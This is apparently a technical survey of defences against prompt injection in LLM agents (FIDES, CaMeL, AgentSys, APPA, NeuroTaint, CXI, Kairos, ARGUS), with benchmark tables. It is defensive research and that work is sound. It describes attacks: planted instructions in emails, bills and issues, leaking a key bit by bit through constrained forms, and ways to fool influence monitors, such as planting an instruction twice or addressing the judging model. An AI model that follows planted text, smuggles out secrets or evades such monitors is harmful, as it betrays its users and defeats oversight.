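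The model can put a reference to hidden text into a tool call, and the program substitutes the text just before the tool runs. The hidden text keeps its own label, separate from the label of the call. A policy can therefore require a trusted context for the choice of tool and recipient while accepting an untrusted message body.

Costa and colleagues use three requests to show how far this goes:

1. The user asks the agent to send the three latest emails to a colleague. The model passes on a reference and never needs to read the emails.
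2. The user asks for a summary of the emails instead. A quarantined model writes the summary, and the main model passes on a reference to it. An email could still make the quarantined model return an empty summary.
3. The user asks for a calendar event if one of the emails requests a meeting. The main model has to know whether there is such a request before it can choose its next step.

For the third request, the main model can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question instead of opening the reference and reading the emails, which would raise the mark. The software running the quarantined model restricts the answer to "yes" or "no", and FIDES records the answer's type in its label. A developer can then permit a sensitive action after an untrusted "yes" but not after untrusted free text. If the answer is "yes", a second quarantined call extracts the meeting's details, which the main model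 passes to the calendar without reading them.

Letting small answers through like this is a deliberate exception to the labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* objects that nobody can tell, on any one run, whether an accepted value is harmless, as the developer intended, or a leak. Costa and colleagues did not use typed answers in their tests, because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them.

Microsoft's released version turns hiding on by default. The triage agent's main model would then receive a reference instead of the hostile issue, and the program would send any request for a summary to the quarantined model. A free-text summary could repeat the planted request, so it keeps the "untrusted" label. The main model has to work from summaries, each of which requires an extra model call. Microsoft's quarantined model cannot hold an exchange longer than one question and answer.

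### What hiding adds to the mark

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without an attack, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Mark and policy checks, no hiding | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

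With policy checks on, hiding untrusted text raised utility by about 8 percentage points on average. It lowered utility in the travel tasks, where many tools accept untrusted contexts anyway and GPT-4o often used the references to hidden text badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%. In later tests by Kolluri and colleagues, FIDES with GPT-5 did better than the mark alone.

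Much of the remaining loss comes from tasks the policy is meant to block. In many banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions. Costa and colleagues classified 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks, as data-dependent, meaning that the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads.

The security results exclude cases that a manual review found the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The unprotected agent let through 152 injections. FIDES without policy checks let through 21, because the model could open a reference and then follow the instructions it read there. With the checks on, no injections succeeded. An agent that could pass references but never open them also resisted every injection, even without checks, but it completed only 38% to 57% of tasks, depending on the task group.

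### CaMeL's program

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the privileged model writes a program for the task before it sees any data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the program is restricted Python code based only on the user's trusted request. An interpreter runs the code and calls the tools. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model as a function, and the interpreter stores the answer in a variable.

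If a user asks the agent to pay the latest electricity bill, the program might do the following:

1. Fetch the bill.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the amount and the account number.
3. Pay that amount into that account.

A planted instruction in the bill cannot add a fourth step, but it can change the account number that the quarantined model returns. CaMeL guards against this by attaching a capability to every value. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a capability as metadata that records where the value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a Python function that checks these records. For a payment, the function might require the account number to come from a trusted source. *SPA* points out that such functions can express rules that a simple comparison of labels cannot, but that the guarantee then depends on people writing each function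 correctly.

Estimates of how much utility CaMeL loses differ. *AgentSys* tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini and found that no attack succeeded, but utility was 30.0%, compared with 63.5% for the undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. GPT-4o-mini is a weak model, so its result probably overstates the loss with current ones. But better code will not remove the whole loss, because policy checks alone halved CaMeL's utility on banking tasks in tests by Garby and colleagues. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than defences that filter text or add warnings to the prompt.

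Girrens and Wang's design, SPA, shows where such losses come from. Its planning model also writes a complete plan once, without seeing any tool results. A checker then follows the labels through the plan and rejects all of it if any step breaks a rule. The quarantined model's output inherits the labels of its inputs, so a summary of an untrusted email is untrusted too.

On AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, the label checks reduced SPA's utility from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checker stopped about 53% of runs, typically because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. Successful attacks fell from four in 949 runs (0.4%) to zero. Nearly all attacks therefore failed even without the checks, either because the plan was written in advance or because the model resisted them. The label checks mainly guard against false values inside a correct plan, and this benchmark rarely tests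 for those.

The benchmark is also becoming less informative. Kravchenko and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, without a defence on 160 of AgentDojo's office runs, and it followed none of the planted instructions.

### AgentSys and its workers

A plan written in advance cannot easily adapt to what the agent finds. AgentSys lets the main agent choose its next step after each result, but gives it only selected fields of that result. With each tool call, the main agent states which fields it wants back, such as the name and email address of each colleague. It does this before the tool runs, so hostile output cannot add to the request. The program then proceeds as follows:

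1. It runs the tool and gives the raw output to a new worker agent. The worker also receives the list of fields and a short record of tool calls, but not the user's request or the main agent's history.
2. The worker extracts the fields. It may call further tools, whose output goes to new workers.
3. If a worker proposes a call with side effects, such as sending an email, a validator model compares the call with the user's request. The validator does not see any raw tool output.
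4. If the validator refuses the call, a sanitiser deletes passages that look like instructions and the worker starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
5. The worker returns an object in JSON, a common format for structured data, and the program discards the worker's context.

The list of fields guides the worker, but the program accepts any object it can parse as JSON. A text field can also contain attacker-written text, so a planted instruction could arrive where a colleague's name should be. If the main model follows that instruction, AgentSys has no further check on its actions, because the validator does not check the main agent's own calls and the returned object has no label for an action gate to use.

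Even so, few attacks succeeded in the tests that *AgentSys* reports. These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-4o-mini:

| Version | Utility without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Validator and sanitiser, no isolated workers | 62.5% | 8.6% |
| Isolated workers only | 56.1% | 2.2% |
| Workers, with every tool result sanitised | 50.9% | 0.2% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% |

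Isolation provided most of the protection. The validator and sanitiser mainly restored utility, because a worker could retry after a refusal instead of failing. Shorter contexts may also have helped keep the main model on task, which would explain why full AgentSys did slightly better than no defence. These rates come with no guarantee like those FIDES gives for labelled actions.

### APPA's child branches

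FIDES and CaMeL build the split between two models into the agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* argues that this design is unnecessarily rigid, and that a program could instead create an isolated conversation whenever it needs one. APPA does this with child branches.

A child branch starts with the parent's label and a copy of the conversation so far. Whatever the child reads changes only the child's label. Kravchenko and colleagues give three ways for a branch to end:

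| How the branch ends | What the parent receives | Parent's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent abandons it | Nothing | Unchanged |
| It returns a labelled value | The value | The parent's label combined with the value's label |
| It returns a cleaned value or a completed form | The checked result | The parent's label combined with one that developers authorised in advance |

If a returned value would restrict the parent, the agent has to accept the restriction first, as it would for an ordinary read. Approvals do not carry over in either direction, so a child cannot use permission that someone gave to the parent.

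An AgentSys worker starts with almost no context, whereas an APPA child starts with the whole task in its context. This makes the child more useful for complicated reading, but any hostile text in the branch is then in the same context as any private data the parent had already read, and only the inherited label protects that data.

Discarding a branch removes its text but doesn't undo its actions. If the child sent an email, APPA keeps it in a log that covers all branches. If a rule allows an announcement to go out only once, an agent therefore can't evade it by sending a second copy from a branch.

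Branching is also harder to install than APPA's checks on tool calls. A company can run those checks in a gateway between the agent and its tools, but branching requires control over what the program sends to the model.

### How much a fixed form can carry

The strictest return from a branch is a completed form, which the parent fixes before the child reads anything untrusted. Fields may contain yes-or-no answers, numbers within set limits, choices from a closed list, or lists of limited length. APPA rejects forms with free text or numbers without set limits.

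Kravchenko and colleagues describe an agent that reads a public issue tracker through a form with a ticket number, a severity and a component. They do not give the number of options, but suppose the triage agent's form allows 10,000 ticket numbers, 4 severities and 8 components. The number of different messages the child can return is:

10,000 × 4 × 8 = 320,000

A choice among 320,000 messages carries log₂ 320,000 ≈ 18.3 bits of information. The ticket number accounts for 13.3 of these, the severity for 2 and the component for 3. If the agent opens 50 branches in a session, the returns can carry up to about 914 bits in total.

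The main model receives ticket numbers and categories but no free text, so the wording of a planted request stays in the branch. In ordinary text at 8 bits per character, 914 bits would be about 114 characters, enough for a short instruction, but nothing in the ticket numbers and categories looks like a request to open the secrets file.

The count matters more for secrets. Suppose a child has read a private file containing a 128-bit key, and the developers treat completed forms as public. An attacker who controls the child's answers could encode the key in seven forms. Checking a form's shape does not make its contents safe to publish, and Kravchenko and colleagues let whoever deploys the system decide whether to treat forms as public.

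A smaller form reduces the risk. If the agent opened the branch to read issue 17, the program already has the ticket number, so the form can omit it. That leaves 32 possible messages, or 5 bits per return and 250 bits over 50 returns. Omitting the number also prevents the child from naming the wrong ticket.

The child can still give a false answer that the form permits, such as marking a serious security flaw as low severity. Developers therefore decide separately whether to treat the answer as trusted. Unless they have authorised this, the answer stays untrusted, and a trusted parent that accepts it becomes untrusted too. The triage agent would then lose `write_file` just as if it had read the issue directly, although the planted request would still be outside its context.

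Developers can limit the damage from false answers by choosing which options are available. In one group of APPA's tests, the agent sorted emails that could contain planted instructions. The policy let it use only the categories "normal" and "spam", so a hostile email could not be marked "important".

### How APPA was tested

Kravchenko and colleagues report 6,600 test runs on two benchmarks:

- AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark, has 24 tasks about poisoned memory, hijacked decisions and stolen data.
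- Bench-Corp, which they designed themselves, has 20 tasks from company life, such as handling an anonymous complaint or sending contract terms after legal clearance.

The evaluation used GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model ran every task five times with standard prompts and five times with "chaos" prompts, which encouraged it to take shortcuts and follow instructions embedded in content. The evaluation compared five set-ups on each benchmark, including agents without effective restrictions and two configurations of FIDES.

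APPA's checks were on in 1,320 of the runs, and no attack succeeded in any of them. Utility ranged from 64.2% to 76.7% on AgentThreatBench and from 87% to 91% on Bench-Corp. The chaos prompts gave these results, with utility first and attack success second:

| Benchmark and model | Unrestricted | FIDES, labels only | FIDES with hiding | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench, Luna | 85.0% / 50.0% | 60.8% / 25.0% | 24.2% / 5.0% | 70.0% / 0% |
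| AgentThreatBench, DeepSeek | 97.5% / 66.7% | 74.2% / 30.0% | 74.2% / 25.0% | 69.2% / 0% |
| AgentThreatBench, Gemini | 95.0% / 40.0% | 64.2% / 30.8% | 53.3% / 18.3% | 76.7% / 0% |
| Bench-Corp, Luna | 91% / 35% | 36% / 34% | 38% / 31% | 89% / 0% |
| Bench-Corp, DeepSeek | 92% / 38% | 38% / 35% | 39% / 31% | 89% / 0% |
| Bench-Corp, Gemini | 92% / 30% | 45% / 26% | 43% / 29% | 91% / 0% |

The unrestricted results show that the attacks worked and most tasks were possible. On AgentThreatBench, APPA's protection lowered utility by 15 to 28 percentage points. Some of this loss comes from the scoring, since APPA nearly always failed three memory tasks because its correct answer lacked the exact phrase the benchmark requires. On Bench-Corp the loss was at most 3 points, but Kravchenko and colleagues built that benchmark to exercise APPA's own mechanisms.

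The comparison with FIDES is weaker evidence because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote both FIDES policies, and these lacked several rules that Bench-Corp tests. The missing rules include those on exact recipients, required earlier steps, outside approval and limits on repeated actions. One task, for example, depends on a rule that a release announcement may go out only once. A failure on that task results from the missing rule and does not show that FIDES could not enforce it.

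The labels-only policy had a similar gap on AgentThreatBench, where it did not check information that passed from memory to the user. With standard prompts, this let FIDES complete all 150 runs of the memory tasks, while APPA completed 71. With chaos prompts, 103 of 150 memory attacks on the same FIDES configuration succeeded.

Kravchenko and colleagues also removed parts of APPA and ran Luna on Bench-Corp again. With full APPA, Luna had completed 88.0% of the runs. Utility fell to 56.5% without child branches and to 35% without APPA's lists of ways to proceed after a refusal. No attack succeeded in either case, so on this benchmark the branches and lists preserved utility, while the remaining checks were enough to stop the attacks. The runs with full APPA were earlier than the other two sets, so changes in the model service could explain part of the difference.

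### Reading a result of zero

Zero successes in 1,320 runs does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose every run has the same chance p of a successful attack, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no successes is then:

(1 − p)¹³²⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 0.23%. At any higher true rate, a result of zero would occur less than 5% of the time, so 0.23% is the usual 95% upper bound.

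The runs were not independent, however, because each of the 44 task designs was run 30 times (three models, two kinds of prompt and five repetitions). If all 30 runs of a design had the same outcome, the evidence would amount to 44 observations, and the same calculation would give an upper bound of 6.6%. The appropriate bound for these tasks lies between the two figures, depending on how much outcomes varied between runs of the same design.

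Both calculations also rely on the 44 designs being a fair sample of what an agent will face. The planted texts stayed the same throughout the tests, but a real attacker could study APPA's forms and look for a permitted answer that does harm.

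## Tracking which inputs influenced an output

FIDES, CaMeL, AgentSys and APPA limit label creep by keeping untrusted text away from the main model. Another approach lets the model read the text but gives each output only the labels of the inputs that influenced it. In the eight-step release task, the new version number does not depend on the stranger's bug report. If the program could verify this, it could label the version number "trusted" and allow the file change, even with the report in the context.

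The high-water mark covers the whole context because no reliable record exists of which inputs a model used. Influence-based labels need a substitute for that record. A program can remove an input and run the model without it, where a mistake in choosing what to remove mostly makes the answer worse. It can instead estimate whether the input affected the output, but a wrong estimate can put a clean label on an action that an attacker caused.

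### Running the model with fewer inputs

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, described an early method based on removal:

1. The model answers from the full context, and the program computes the context's high-water mark.
2. The program picks a less restrictive label, such as "trusted", and sets aside every document that this label does not cover.
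3. The program measures how likely the model finds its original answer without those documents. If the answer is almost as likely as before, the program accepts the less restrictive label.
4. The model answers again from the remaining documents only. The program returns the new answer with the less restrictive label.

Step 3 uses perplexity, which is low when the model finds an answer likely. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is:

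(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If every token has a probability of 0.5 with the full context, the perplexity is 2. If the probability falls to 0.4 without the untrusted documents, the perplexity rises to 2.5. The program accepts the smaller context if the rise is within a tolerance that the developer sets, so here the tolerance would have to be at least 0.5.

Step 4 justifies the label because the model generates the new answer without the documents that the program set aside. The new answer therefore cannot repeat or follow anything in them. If an attacker makes a page more influential, the original answer becomes less likely without that page, so the stricter label stays in place.

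Testing labels instead of individual documents saves many runs. Ten documents have 1,024 possible subsets, but if the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", only one smaller context needs testing. The search finds every least restrictive label only if adding a document never makes the original answer less likely. Real models do not always behave this way, so the method can miss a better label. On each of three datasets, it found the exact label in at least 75% of cases.

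Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected in *RTBAS* that this takes 16 to 64 extra model calls with a typical set of four to six security levels, and that the method labels a single answer without specifying how labels carry over to later tool calls. RTBAS screens the agent's history before each response or tool call. In one version, a second model judges which parts of the history matter for the next step. In another, a small trained network does this using attention scores, which are similar to the attention weights in AgentWatcher. RTBAS then masks the other parts from the main model. If the labels on the remaining parts break the policy, RTBAS asks the user to confirm the call.

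On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy and lost about 2% of utility under attack. But the attention scores did not cleanly separate relevant from irrelevant inputs. Among inputs that a tool call depended on, 14% of scores fell below 0.2 when the agent ran on GPT-4o, and 44% did when it ran on Claude. A cut-off at 0.2 would therefore have masked many inputs that the agent needed.

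Masked text cannot directly influence the next call, but the screener must read the whole history, including any planted text. A hostile page might lead the screener to mask a trusted restriction, such as a spending limit. The main model could then propose a payment above the limit even though its context contained only trusted text. The method by Siddiqui and colleagues is less exposed to this because it removes documents by label, and no model chooses which trusted documents to keep.

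These results came from models that are now old. Six of the ten researchers behind the 2024 method later worked on FIDES, which hides text instead of removing it. Removing text also doesn't help with a task that needs the untrusted text, such as fixing the reported bug.

### Copies, paraphrases and choices

Without a second run, a program has to infer influence from what the model produced. How hard this is depends on what the model did with the input. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, studied 8,119 pairs of inputs and outputs from real programs that call language models. They distinguish five levels by how much of the input survives:

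| What survives | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The exact words | The phrase "GDP of France" | A sentence containing that phrase |
| The meaning | "Fix the login bug" | "Resolve the authentication issue" |
| The main points | A 500-word document | A two-sentence summary |
| One signal | A product review | The score "4" |
| Nothing visible | An instruction to be a helpful assistant | Text with no trace of the instruction |

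A program can find text copied word for word from an input by comparing strings. To find a paraphrase, it has to compare meanings, and two texts on the same subject can have similar meanings even if neither influenced the other. An output such as a score of 4 is even harder to trace, because thousands of different reviews could have produced it.

In the last row, the input may have influenced the output without any of its content appearing there. For example, an instruction to be helpful can affect the whole answer. Xu and colleagues check whether an input's content appears in the output, so their analysis records no flow in this case. This test is useful for finding bugs in code, and it raised F1 to 81.7%, compared with 47.5% for a rule that assumes every input reached the output. But a security gate based on the same test could miss a document that changed the agent's choice of action if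 none of the document's content appeared in the output.

Such a choice is an implicit flow, which Denning distinguished from copying in 1976. Conventional taint trackers often miss implicit flows too. *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (2015) notes that specialised hardware for taint tracking ignores them and often misses some explicit flows. According to *Finding Tizen security bugs through whole-system static analysis* (2015), methods that only observe a running program cannot detect certain implicit flows. An analyst can read the code of ordinary software to see which conditions control an action, but a language model has no readable line of code that determines when it calls a tool.

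### The overdue invoice

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this weakness. A user asks an agent to check a vendor's latest message and, if it concerns an overdue invoice, to fetch the vendor's payment history. Fetching the history is a sensitive action. The user typed the tool's argument, and an attacker controls the message.

The proof concerns a system that lets the agent read the message and tracks untrusted data into the arguments of tool calls. The system asks for confirmation only if an argument contains such data. The proof compares two runs:

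| | The message says the invoice is overdue | The message says it is already settled |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Fetches the payment history | Does not fetch it |
| Where the argument comes from | The user | No call, so no argument |
| Taint that the system finds | None | None |
| Confirmations that the system requests | None | None |

The user's request and the empty record of confirmations are the same in both runs. Only the attacker's message differs, yet the agent takes the sensitive action in one run and not in the other. The message therefore controlled the action. Better string matching would not detect this influence, because the tool's argument contains nothing from the message.

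The proof does not apply to a high-water mark for the whole context. Under FIDES's basic rule, reading the message would make the context untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted context for this tool would block the fetch. It would also block the fetch if the message were honest, even though the user asked for the fetch to depend on the message. If the attacker falsely wrote that the invoice was settled, no action gate would detect it, because the agent would never propose the call.

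PerMIT, a design for agent memory, hides a message from the main model until a person or a checking model has confirmed its content or a summary of it. The record of what the program displayed for confirmation therefore includes whatever determines the action. The person or checking model can still confirm a false statement.

### NeuroTaint's test on 400 scenarios

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for both copied content and implicit influence. It audits the log of a completed run, so it can help an investigator trace the source of an action but does not stop the action. It links each tool result to later steps, including steps in another session if the agent stored the text and retrieved it later. For each sensitive action, it then looks for evidence in this order:

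1. **A marker:** NeuroTaint adds a unique code to a tool result when it arrives, and checks whether the code appears in the action's arguments.
2. **Shared wording:** it measures how much of the text in the arguments also appears in the source, in the same order.
3. **Similar meaning:** it converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares them.
4. **Similar passages:** it splits a long source into parts and compares each one, in case a planted instruction is only a small part of the page.
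5. **A counterfactual:** if it has found no link so far, it gives a model two versions of the history, one with the source and one with a neutral placeholder. The model predicts whether the agent would still have made the same call without the source.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, the untrusted source is meant to influence the sensitive action. The comparison was with a baseline that they call FIDES. These are some of the results:

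| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the choice of action only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Influence across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Meaning that survives several rewrites | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| **All with influence** | 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Source and action both present, no influence | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Source and action on the same topic, no influence | 14 | 14 | 9 |
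| **All without influence** | 200 | 16 | 106 |

The baseline missed 23 of the 40 choice-only scenarios, which is surprising for a supposedly conservative method. It flags a run if it finds a known path from a source tool to a sensitive tool, but it keeps no high-water mark. A high-water mark would treat everything after an untrusted read as tainted, so it should catch these cases whenever the source is labelled correctly.

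Much of the shortfall seems to come from gaps in this bookkeeping. The baseline flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Its list of paths may not have matched those frameworks' tools. Its record of sources was also lost when a session ended, and it caught only one of ten scenarios with trusted or unlabelled sources. The misses therefore do not show that a correctly maintained high-water mark underestimates influence. The 94 false alarms are closer to what such a mark would produce, because in those cases an untrusted source was present but did not affect the action.

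Almost all of NeuroTaint's false alarms came from the 14 scenarios in which an input and the output only shared a topic, all of which it flagged. For example, an agent might read a stranger's page about a security flaw and then write a report on the same flaw from the company's notes. The report would resemble the page without being based on it.

The result of one false alarm in 140 scenarios may understate how often NeuroTaint raises false alarms. Cai and colleagues normally counted two texts as similar if they scored above 0.60, but raised the threshold to 0.95 for what they call safe-control policies. If these policies covered the harmless scenarios, NeuroTaint required a closer match in the cases where an alarm would have been wrong. A company that deployed it could not set the threshold this way, because it would not know in advance which runs were harmless.

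The results also depend on the agent's model. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint flagged only 55% of the scenarios that were meant to involve influence. Some of this drop may have occurred because the stronger model ignored some attacks, so the 55% doesn't measure detection alone.

### When the estimate is wrong

An audit can tolerate some errors because a person or another model can review its findings. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 runs that NeuroTaint had flagged, it marked 179 of the 187 real cases as unsafe and cleared all 16 false alarms. An action gate that used the same kind of estimate to relax labels could tolerate fewer errors, because if it missed an influence, it would treat the attacker's choice as the user's and let the action run.

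NeuroTaint missed 3 of the 40 choice-only cases, or 7.5%. Even if the cases were independent, a sample this small would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 20%. An attacker can also look for text that the estimate handles badly, just as adaptive attackers did with injection classifiers. NeuroTaint's counterfactual test suggests several ways to do this:

- **Plant the instruction twice.** NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time. If two pages contain the same instruction, the agent may still follow one after the test removes the other, so neither page appears to have caused the action. Removing all untrusted documents together, as Siddiqui and colleagues do, avoids this problem.
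- **Ask for something routine.** The model has to predict whether the agent would have acted anyway. It may answer yes if the action is a normal part of the work, such as fetching a payment history.
- **Address the model that judges.** That model reads the original history, so planted text can try to convince it that the action was the user's idea.

Cai and colleagues fixed the scenarios before they compared the detectors, so the results do not measure how well NeuroTaint would withstand such attempts.

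When a high-water mark overestimates influence, it blocks a legitimate action and the user notices, but when an estimate misses influence, it allows a harmful action that may go unnoticed. Estimates are therefore better suited to investigating incidents, or to choosing runs for a person to review, than to lifting restrictions automatically.

### Deciding again at the action

Other designs leave the model's reasoning alone and check the action it proposes. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* describes one such design, CXI, which covers both kinds of flow. The program checks each sensitive value in a call and whether the call should happen at all. It keeps one record of what could have influenced each value and another of what could have influenced the decision to make, repeat or schedule the call.

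These records cover influence as well as copied text. A tool's name may come from a trusted list, but if a stranger's message led the model to choose that tool, CXI treats the choice as untrusted. In the invoice example, the argument would pass because the user typed it, but the call would still fail because the vendor's message determined whether it was made. Trusted code could allow the call by confirming in the company's own accounts that the invoice is overdue and authorising this one call.

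CXI ties every permission to one exact action. Text that other software will execute, such as a database command or a code patch, needs separate permission for its exact effect. In 400 test runs, a coding agent completed 231 tasks safely, and no call ran without the required permissions.

The guarantee assumes that the records leave out no influence. If a model has read hostile text, the records may have to list that text as an influence on almost every choice, which has the same effect as labelling the whole context. CXI gets its flexibility from the narrow permissions that trusted code adds, and it does not need to guess which text the model ignored.

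*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) moves the check outside the agent. Kairos runs the agent in a virtual machine and observes what crosses the machine's boundary. A tool call and a script that the agent wrote both appear there as file operations or network requests, so the agent cannot avoid the check by writing its own code. Kairos tracks where the data in each operation came from. It lets the operation through if the values come from trusted sources and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It can also refuse the operation or hold it until more evidence is available.

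Suppose a setup guide from a stranger tells a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits code. Many projects use hooks legitimately, so Kairos lets the agent continue working but writes the new file to a temporary copy that only the agent can see. When the agent commits its code, the hook runs and tries to send out the user's private key, but Kairos blocks the transfer. A separate model or a person then reviews what happened and discards the hook before it reaches the user's real files.

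On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, while utility without an attack was 85.1%, compared with 82.7% for the undefended agent. A strict version that refused everything the policy could not approve had about the same attack success rate but completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks. The reviewing model therefore restored much of the utility with little measured loss of security, but it reads untrusted text and can make mistakes. Kairos limits the damage by using it only for operations that the policy leaves undecided.

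Kairos guarantees that nothing leaves the virtual machine without a decision, even if an attacker controls the agent completely. Its source tracking is weaker because it assumes that the agent does not deliberately disguise data, for example by encoding a key before sending it. Hempel and colleagues compare this limit to taint tracking's inability to follow implicit flows. Kairos's policy also checks where the values in an operation came from, not why the agent chose to act. If the accounts service is allowed to receive the user's data, the policy would release the request for the vendor's payment history even if the message about the overdue invoice was false.

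## Attacks that break no labelling rule

A false message about an overdue invoice can make an agent fetch a payment history even when every label is correct, because labels don't show whether a message is true. An attacker can therefore influence decisions, payments and reports while the agent stays within its policy.

### Decisions based on hostile material

Suppose a conference organiser asks an agent to score a submitted paper. The paper claims that leading experts consider it the best work in its field, so the agent raises the score. The agent has called no forbidden tool and leaked nothing, and it read the paper because the organiser asked it to.

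Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call this judgement manipulation. They argue that a secure agent needs four properties. Its actions must follow from the user's instructions, its data must go only where the rules permit, its tools must do only what they declare, and its decisions must resist hostile influence. They call the last property judgement integrity and define it as:

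J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the untrusted document and J is the agent's decision. The attacker inserts text δ, which has no bearing on the right answer. If δ is a boast added to a paper, for example, the paper's score should therefore be the same with and without it.

Qu and colleagues reviewed eleven defences and found that none guarantees protection against manipulated judgement. They credit CaMeL with full protection against planted instructions and forbidden data flows, but with none against manipulated judgement. Five other defences offer partial protection against it, mostly by detecting or removing suspicious text.

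The definition also leaves out false evidence. An invented experimental result in the paper is relevant to the score, and it could mislead a careful human reviewer too. To stop both kinds of manipulation, a labelling rule would have to forbid decisions based on text from anyone with an interest in the outcome. The agent could then no longer review papers, screen CVs or compare products using sellers' descriptions.

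Protecting the decision itself is more realistic in a narrow field. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that decide when machines need maintenance. The monitor can check decisions against sensor readings and physical limits, and if it detects an attack, it refers the decision to a person. An attacker who can't change the decision may still be able to force repeated referrals, which stops the agent from doing useful work.

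### Wrong values in permitted actions

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, but the bill in the inbox is a forgery with the attacker's account number. The agent chooses the right tool for the payment the user requested and copies the account number correctly.

A rule that accepts account numbers only from the user's saved payees would stop this payment. It would also block the first payment to any new supplier and payments to an existing supplier that has changed banks. The user could approve these individually, but would need to check the account number against a source other than the bill.

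Signatures alone do not solve this. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) analyses the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed mandates to record what the user has authorised. Of the 48 threats the paper lists, 10 involve mandates whose effect differs from what the user intended. An attacker can influence the material the agent uses to prepare a mandate, and the signatures may still verify.

A policy can restrict values more closely if it refers to reliable records. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a system in which a model writes a policy for each task before the agent reads any outside content. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week, the policy can require the agent to list the transactions first. It then permits a payment only to a sender in that list, and only for a matching amount.

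A policy based on the user's request works less well when the request is vague. If the user says "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains emails from two Bobs, the policy permits a reply to either one, including an attacker using that name. Requiring an exact address in every request would prevent this, but would also block ordinary requests that leave the agent to look up the address.

### Misleading answers

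A user might ask for a summary of a product's safety record, and planted text might make the agent leave out a recall. The agent calls no tool when it writes its final answer, so an action gate has nothing to check. In tests of Sapien on AgentDojo, 36% of the attacks that the policies allowed shared a single goal, which only required the agent to output a certain sentence.

To stop untrusted text from putting false claims in the agent's answer, a program that relies on labels would have to treat the answer as a sink and block untrusted content from reaching it. The agent could then no longer summarise web pages or emails from strangers. The program could instead show the source beside each claim, which would let the agent answer but leave the user to judge whether the source is right.

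Planted text can also persuade an agent to abandon its task. Tiffany and colleagues say that Sapien does not prevent this, because an agent that stops working makes no unauthorised call. A rule against stopping would also force the agent to continue when the text gives a good reason to stop, such as a genuine notice that a product is unsafe.

### Checking the evidence for an action

ARGUS, the defence that Weng and colleagues built, examines why an agent proposes an action. It lets the agent rely on outside text, but only on passages that fit the task and the earlier evidence:

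1. A model derives limits on the task from the user's request.
2. When the agent reads something, a model divides it into passages and marks each one "benign" or "anomalous". For example, a bill might demand a service charge under a compliance policy. The demand is anomalous unless the agent has already found a policy that supports it.
3. Before an action that changes something, a model traces each argument of the call back to the passages that support it.
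4. If an argument relies on an anomalous passage, another check asks whether the benign passages alone would justify it.
5. A last check compares the whole action with the limits from step 1.

Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on AgentLure, their benchmark of 40 tasks with eight attacks each. In every task, the agent has to find some of the details in outside text, and the attacks are written to fit that text. The agent and ARGUS's own checks both ran on GPT-4o-mini. The comparison included these defences:

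| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.8% | 92.5% |
| Delimiters | Marks outside text as data | 34.7% | 92.5% |
| ToolFilter | Permits only tools the request seems to need | 8.8% | 65.0% |
| DRIFT | Checks actions against a plan and masks conflicting instructions | 8.1% | 80.0% |
| MELON | Repeats the run with parts masked and compares the tool calls | 1.6% | 65.0% |
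| ARGUS | Checks the evidence for each action | 3.8% | 87.5% |

ToolFilter cannot stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs, such as a second payment during a payment task. ARGUS can, but most of its protection depends on a model marking the right passages as anomalous. When Weng and colleagues treated every text as a single benign passage, attack success rose to 25.0%.

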